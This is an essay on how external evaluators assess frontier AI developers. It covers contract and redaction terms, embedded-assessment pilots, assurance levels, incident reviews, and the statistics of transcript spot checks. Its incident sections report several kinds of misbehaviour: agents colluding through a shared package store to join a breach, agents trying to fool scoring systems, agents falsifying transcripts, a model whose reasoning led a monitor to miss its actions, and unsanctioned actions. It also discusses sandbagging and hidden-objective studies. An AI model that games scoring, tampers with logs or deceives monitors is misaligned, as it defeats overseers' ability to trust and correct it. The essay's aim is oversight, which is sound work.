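Another clause ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has released to the public. It also allows disclosures that a law or court requires. But the clause uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different contract. An evaluator whose contract contained only the first two clauses would need approval even to publish tests of a public model. Even with the two-year limit, a warning about a checkpoint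 from early 2025 might not come out until 2027, when few people would still be using that model.

Keeping the contract terms secret can make a report harder to interpret. If a contract allows four days of testing and the evaluator thinks it needed twenty, the evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to say so. OpenAI doesn't always enforce this secrecy, since SecureBio has publicly described how long it had to test several of the company's models.

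OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clauses don't limit its review to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. The company has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it has rejected, if any, because an evaluator would probably have to keep the rejection secret too.

### How the terms changed in 2026

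For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, asked each one which non-public facts METR could use in the public version, and then wrote that version. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the public version, whereas some of METR's earlier arrangements had required it to submit reports for approval.

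Each company could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without notice in the text.

The next arrangement gave evaluators deeper access but weaker publication rights. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and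 Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed in advance that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they couldn't independently disclose what it redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they never intended the exercise to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

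OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire differ from these earlier arrangements and from one another:

| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | Duration | Who may redact | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company's most capable internal models, raw chain of thought, and non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Assessment window from February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Each company, for its own non-public information | Yes, though METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |
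| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | OpenAI | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, plus approved staff | Four months | OpenAI | Yes, and they can explain how the redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
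| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI | They can say if restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |

Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve training, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. The AI commentator thezvi compares Goodfire's work to ordinary contract work.

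Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one.

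If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go straight to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so someone other than the managers responsible for the models will see the findings, but appeals stay within OpenAI's own governance.

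Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism deserves an answer. Different tasks can justify different access, since Transluce doesn't need the whole codebase to judge whether a set of alignment tests is good. It is harder to see why the task should affect whether an evaluator may tell readers about a redaction.

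Evaluators with wide access also need enough time to use it. When two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

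### Apollo's rules on redactions and employees

Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it might look bad.

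These rules protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. A transcript in which a model sabotages its own monitoring would be unfavourable to OpenAI, but it might also contain confidential details of how the monitor works. OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason for removing the transcript, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the unfavourable content had influenced the decision. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and say that some evidence was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

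Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during a training run. Apollo can publish the finding if the system logs show the gap. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI won't, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to a claim relevant to monitoring, but apparently can't report the claim itself.

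Requiring some confirmation is reasonable, because an engineer can misremember or know only part of what happened. But OpenAI can refuse to attest to the claim in exactly the cases where the engineer's word is the only evidence. The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable doesn't clearly apply to such a refusal. A fairer rule might let Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's response.

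OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee worried about a manager's decision might not want the company to know about that conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which would avoid this problem.

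### From "employee-like access" to the November agreements

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company too.

Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles and priorities it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that assessors would examine OpenAI's "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Among other things, they would check whether OpenAI's teams had followed the conditions in those arguments. OpenAI's document also let developers request redactions and gave them time to fix problems before publication.

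Delaying publication makes sense when attackers could exploit a flaw. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from flaws in a model's behaviour. Under the policy, security vulnerabilities are those with a feasible technical fix, and developers should hear about them first. A tendency to deceive users, by contrast, may have no quick fix. If an evaluator had to wait for one, the developer could postpone the report for months while people kept using the model without knowing about the problem.

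Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argued that meaningful outside testing required "employee-equivalent access". In November, Apollo accepted a pilot with more limited access, covering particular models and periods, to test agreed claims. It called the pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce said outright that its access in its own pilot was not comparable to an employee's.

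METR's assignment is also narrower than it requested. In October METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is less expansive than METR's proposal.

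Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see how employees discuss a problem. According to thezvi, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though OpenAI suggested a version of that question in September.

#### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says each assessor's access depends on what its evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive models and tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which the company says balance deep access with confidentiality. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards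 yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to The Straits Times. This concern justifies secure devices and some limits on what evaluators can publish about a model's design. It is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from talking to an employee who wants to discuss whether a safeguard works, because they could learn about the problem without learning how to reproduce the model.

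A pilot is a sensible way to find out which protections are necessary, and OpenAI already intends to bring Transluce back with broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention this promise when it announced the agreements. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented them as supporting its White House commitment to independent assessment. That commitment never specified employee-like access, so the agreements can satisfy it without satisfying Altman's promise.

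### The dismissed researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

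The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

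Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator could share something that company rules prohibit, and a company could enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Without seeing the messages that OpenAI objected to, outsiders can't judge whether its decision was fair. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss these three employees, others may now be more careful about talking to evaluators. Clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would help, whichever account is closer to the truth.

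All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements to their access during Balesni's last week at the company. Colleagues couldn't explain to Balesni why this was still happening, given what Altman had promised. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

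They have a personal dispute with OpenAI, so readers might discount their account of its motives. But the assessors' own announcements confirm the main factual point, that their access is narrower than an employee's. It will be easier to judge whether this is a temporary stage or a permanent retreat once OpenAI has set the terms for Transluce's second visit and any further work with the other assessors.

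### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise, at least for one evaluator, METR. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories.

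OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the best comparison, because Apollo is also sending six people and has published fairly detailed terms:

| Point | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, with a few exclusions | Information needed to test agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest others |
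| Publication | No veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs attestation or independent proof for what employees say |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely unfavourable findings |
| Disputing redactions | METR can publicly say whether they were justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

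Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears architecture leaks but says it will generally try to share those details, with internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The METR team works separately from other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic, and those researchers can't see the team's work.

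These protections show that a developer can give outsiders broad access and still guard against leaks. They don't prove that OpenAI could safely do the same with four organisations at once, which Anthropic hasn't tried either. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions.

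SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish its findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

METR had to negotiate these terms with Anthropic. According to NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic had recently become more flexible. So neither company's public promise settled its terms, but the terms METR got from Anthropic were much closer to the original idea.

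### What can a reader conclude from a report?

Suppose evaluators need a developer's approval to publish reports on its unreleased models. They test ten models and find a serious problem in three. If the developer approves all seven favourable reports but only one of the three unfavourable ones, one of the eight published reports (12.5%) describes a serious problem, although the evaluators found one in 30% of the models. Readers would get the wrong impression even if every published report were accurate.

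Nobody has shown that OpenAI used its 2025 terms to block unfavourable reports, but readers can't rule it out from the published reports alone. An unfavourable report published under those terms is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had a reason to block it. A favourable report is weaker evidence about OpenAI's models as a group, because unfavourable ones may be missing.

METR's Frontier Risk Report had no approval step, so readers can take its conclusions as METR's own. According to its redaction statement, METR considered none of the missing material important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about this, and METR, which needs the companies' cooperation, says it was reluctant to challenge redactions. Because companies could withdraw silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth one joined and then left. METR avoided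 inviting comparisons between the companies, so the lack of a ranking doesn't mean that the four were equally safe.

Readers of the public summary of the METR and Redwood pilot can infer that the monitoring system had weaknesses, because the evaluators wouldn't have reported any if there were none, but the summary may leave out important ones. The evaluators weren't free to mention redactions, so the lack of any mention doesn't show that nothing was redacted.

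Readers of Transluce's report will need to check which models it covers. If Transluce found deception in 2% of tests on a released model and 10% on an internal one, it could publish only the 2% figure. That figure would be correct but a poor guide to the models OpenAI's own staff were using. The board's committee would see both figures. Transluce's list of refused requests will help readers judge whether the published tests were thorough, but it won't reveal the unpublished result.

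If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, that would be worth noticing, but the reason could be that an employee was wrong, that the information was a genuine secret, or that OpenAI didn't want the public to know it. When Apollo publishes a conclusion without the supporting evidence, readers have to rely heavily on Apollo's reputation, because other experts can't check the reasoning.

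METR's terms at Anthropic let readers infer the most. If METR criticises a redaction, readers know that the missing material may matter, and if it calls one justified, they have the opinion of someone who saw the original. METR's silence about a redaction would be less reassuring, since it depends on Anthropic for access here too. Readers can infer less from a SecureBio report on Anthropic, because Anthropic could have refused to let SecureBio publish it. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier before they can judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

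## How can anyone check that the requirements were met?

Relying on a hacking test requires checking whether the developer's statements about its models and practices are true, whether the evaluator is competent, independent and careful, and whether a particular set of runs met the test's conditions, such as having no route to the internet. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, Irregular was an experienced evaluator working for four leading developers, but its test machines could get online.

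### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to accept on the company's word.

| Level | Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of API access to several model versions, some internal information, and company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
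| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, safety cases, decision records, and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
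| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

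The scale is meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are true of what the auditors examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might find that the public model is well protected while employees use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The company might also change a filter the week after the audit. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

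Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Many pre-release tests still fall short of AAL-1. For example, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had four with GPT-6 Astra.

METR's recent investigation at Anthropic went much deeper. It lasted 11 weeks and used staff interviews and informal Slack polls as well as benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The length and some of the methods are similar to AAL-2, but METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is only one part of what a company audit would cover.

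Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

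### Checking a developer's argument

METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, with varying access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. After seeing additional non-public material, METR (2026) said in May that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

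The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on much less information, using only Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and METR's conclusions didn't change. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in the company's argument but can't check whether its factual claims are true.

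For another section of the same report, METR had extensive non-public data from its 11-week investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a safety framework requires extra precautions above a threshold, confirming that the overall risk is low doesn't show whether the company met that requirement.

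#### The gpt-oss review

Outsiders can learn from examining a test they don't run, as in OpenAI's 2025 review of gpt-oss. OpenAI used "malicious fine-tuning" to try to make the model dangerous. METR and other reviewers had to judge whether this attempt was good enough to show if an attacker could push the model past OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risks.

METR describes the scope as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the model. The threat model also excluded actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

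METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts from another model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had retrained in the same way. After a meeting with OpenAI's researchers, it made 17 recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
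| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That adds up to eight, but OpenAI reports nine in its model card. The ninth may be the recommendation to set out clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR considered only partly addressed.

Those criteria mattered because an earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI added synthetic protocols with deliberate errors. It also reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

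OpenAI first told METR that it decides whether a model is "High" through a "holistic process". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, explain its reasons for them or say how it had registered them. METR could say that the experiments had improved, but it couldn't check whether OpenAI had applied its thresholds correctly.

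METR also judged OpenAI's follow-up largely from the published paper. It didn't repeat the fine-tuning, so it could easily have missed a mistake in how OpenAI's staff carried it out. METR's account needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published version. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but the comparison came from its discussion of the "High" criteria, where readers had the least information.

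### Reviews after an incident

Investigators who arrive after a failure know roughly what to look for, but the developer usually decides which records they see and which questions they can answer. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, 2026. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

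METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scoring system. The report explains in detail what the agents did, but because of its scope, it can't establish whether OpenAI's fixes will prevent another breach.

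The extra time on site improved the findings. The investigators returned once to ask how OpenAI had put together its data, and again to examine a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

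The investigators also reported that some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained at least one such change, though all the changes they saw were small. A client that wants to know whether a machine contacted the internet should therefore have network records from equipment the model can't control, as well as the transcripts.

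METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such failures. According to The Decoder, METR wants the investigations to establish which models were involved, what conditions the incident occurred under, and which safeguards were active.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents has broader terms. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees discuss confidential information. It announced the agreement on September 9. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic hadn't yet studied in depth. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December, and its November reports on Anthropic's research are separate from this investigation.

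Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions its own transcripts and employees but not Irregular's records. METR might need those records to determine whether the open connection came from a misunderstanding or a wrong setting. Without them, METR could thoroughly describe how the models behaved and still be unable to explain why the connection was open.

On October 23, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its own analysis of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, alongside an independent report on UK AISI's website. UK AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test, so another organisation would be better placed to judge the institute's part in the failure.

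### Why spot checks miss rare faults

Most tests don't end in an incident, so a client who wants to check them might read a random sample of transcripts. This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. Anthropic's July review found attacks on real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. If someone reads *n* different transcripts at random from that collection, the chance of missing all six is approximately

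(1 − *n*/141,006)⁶

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one attack | Reading time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 36% | 5,000 hours |
| 55,400 | 95% | 27,700 hours |

The last row represents nearly 14 years of full-time work. If each future run had the same independent risk of an attack, a client would need to read about 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an attack. The number is higher because a new batch might contain fewer than six attacks, or none.

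A random sample can also miss rare attacks. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would be about 420 attacks in a collection the size of Anthropic's.

Reviewers can focus on the transcripts most likely to contain a problem, such as very long runs or runs that mention a public web address. They can also use software to search every transcript. But a search can only find what is in the collection. Someone who read all 141,006 transcripts would still have missed Anthropic's January incident, which was in the set that the first search left out.

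Anthropic's second, wider search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. A harder test would be to have someone else plant realistic examples in the transcript collection and count how many the search found.

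AI reviewers can also be misled by the model they are reviewing. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents Anthropic tested them on, but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the model's environment was simulated.

Checking the configuration directly avoids much of this trouble. Attacks were rare, but the open connections that made them possible were presumably much more common. If 10% of the machines in a large test had been online, checking 29 at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If every machine in an environment had the same wrong setting, checking one would have been enough.

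A direct check shows only the state of the machines at the moment of the check, so the client still needs monitoring during the test. Transcripts are more useful for other questions, such as whether the model cheated or whether a confusing prompt worsened its performance.

### Testing the evaluator

A test in a correctly isolated environment can still give a misleading result if the evaluator did a poor job of elicitation. A second evaluator could repeat the test with the same harness, budget and prompts to check whether the first reported its work accurately, or with a different approach to check whether the first missed something. The client has to decide which of these it wants to check.

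The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the scoring criteria and graders the same when comparing results. Prompts can vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance. If a second evaluator uses the same scoring and gets a much higher result, that is good evidence that the first evaluator underestimated the model, as long as the model didn't cheat. Two low results are weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since both evaluators could have missed the same thing.

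Comparing two evaluators' results is unreliable when the tests are small. If each runs 20 attempts at a task that the model completes half the time, their success rates could differ by 30 percentage points through chance alone. A client who treated that gap as proof of careless work would often be wrong. Repeating a test also won't reveal a fault in the test environment if the second team uses the same environment.

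#### Models with a planted ability

The client can also give evaluators a model whose real abilities the client already knows. Researchers can train a model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password, then withhold the password from the evaluator. If the model solves 60 tasks with the password and the evaluator gets it to solve 45 without it, the evaluator has recovered 75% of the model's measured performance.

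Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning such models on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability. An evaluator who isn't allowed to fine-tune might therefore miss an ability because of the developer's access rules rather than a lack of skill.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

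These tests come closest to measuring an evaluator's skill directly, but a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged during ordinary training. Evaluators may also work harder than usual when they know they are being tested. A client could reduce this problem by including a model with a planted ability in ordinary work without identifying it, if the contract allows this. The result would still apply only to the kind of ability tested, so finding hidden hacking skills wouldn't show that an evaluator can find hidden biology skills.

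#### Standards and accreditation

SecureBio says its principles expand on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for operating conditions, and that it follows them in every assessment. Clients and readers can compare a report with those principles, but SecureBio's commitment is not an outside check.

Accreditation would add a check on auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialist subjects. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

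The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, recommends that professional associations vet their members, investigate complaints and strike off members. It also suggests that associations consider requiring members to give them access to client information for oversight. For AI evaluators, this would depend on developers, whose contracts often prohibit sharing results from unreleased models.

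Regulators are still working out what an accredited evaluator would have to prove. In June, about 11 months after the EU Code's publication, the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators under the Code.

Accreditation would help clients exclude unqualified evaluators, which will matter more if audit laws attract new firms. But it might have done little to prevent the incidents at Irregular, which had the experience and customers that an accreditor would probably look for. The most useful scheme would examine samples of completed work as well as staff qualifications and written policies.

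### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

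In an audit published in December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right place.

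Frontier AI laws will probably avoid some of these problems. Whether a developer must be audited in Illinois depends on its revenue and computing power, so it has less room to decide that the law doesn't apply. The law will also cover few companies, so officials could list them and quickly notice a missing audit.

A superficial audit would be much harder to notice. New York City at least required auditors to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, whereas Illinois doesn't name the standards that auditors must use. The comptroller found more problems by re-examining cases that the agency had already checked, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Illinois could likewise choose one or two developers each year and have a second team repeat parts of the audit, with access to the same records.

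Waiting for complaints would probably work even less well for AI developers than for employers. A job applicant can see whether an employer has posted an audit, but hardly anyone outside a developer can see that it skipped a safety test or gave an auditor misleading records. Employees and evaluators are the most likely to know. For complaints to be useful, their contracts would have to let them tell the regulator what they had seen without first asking the developer.
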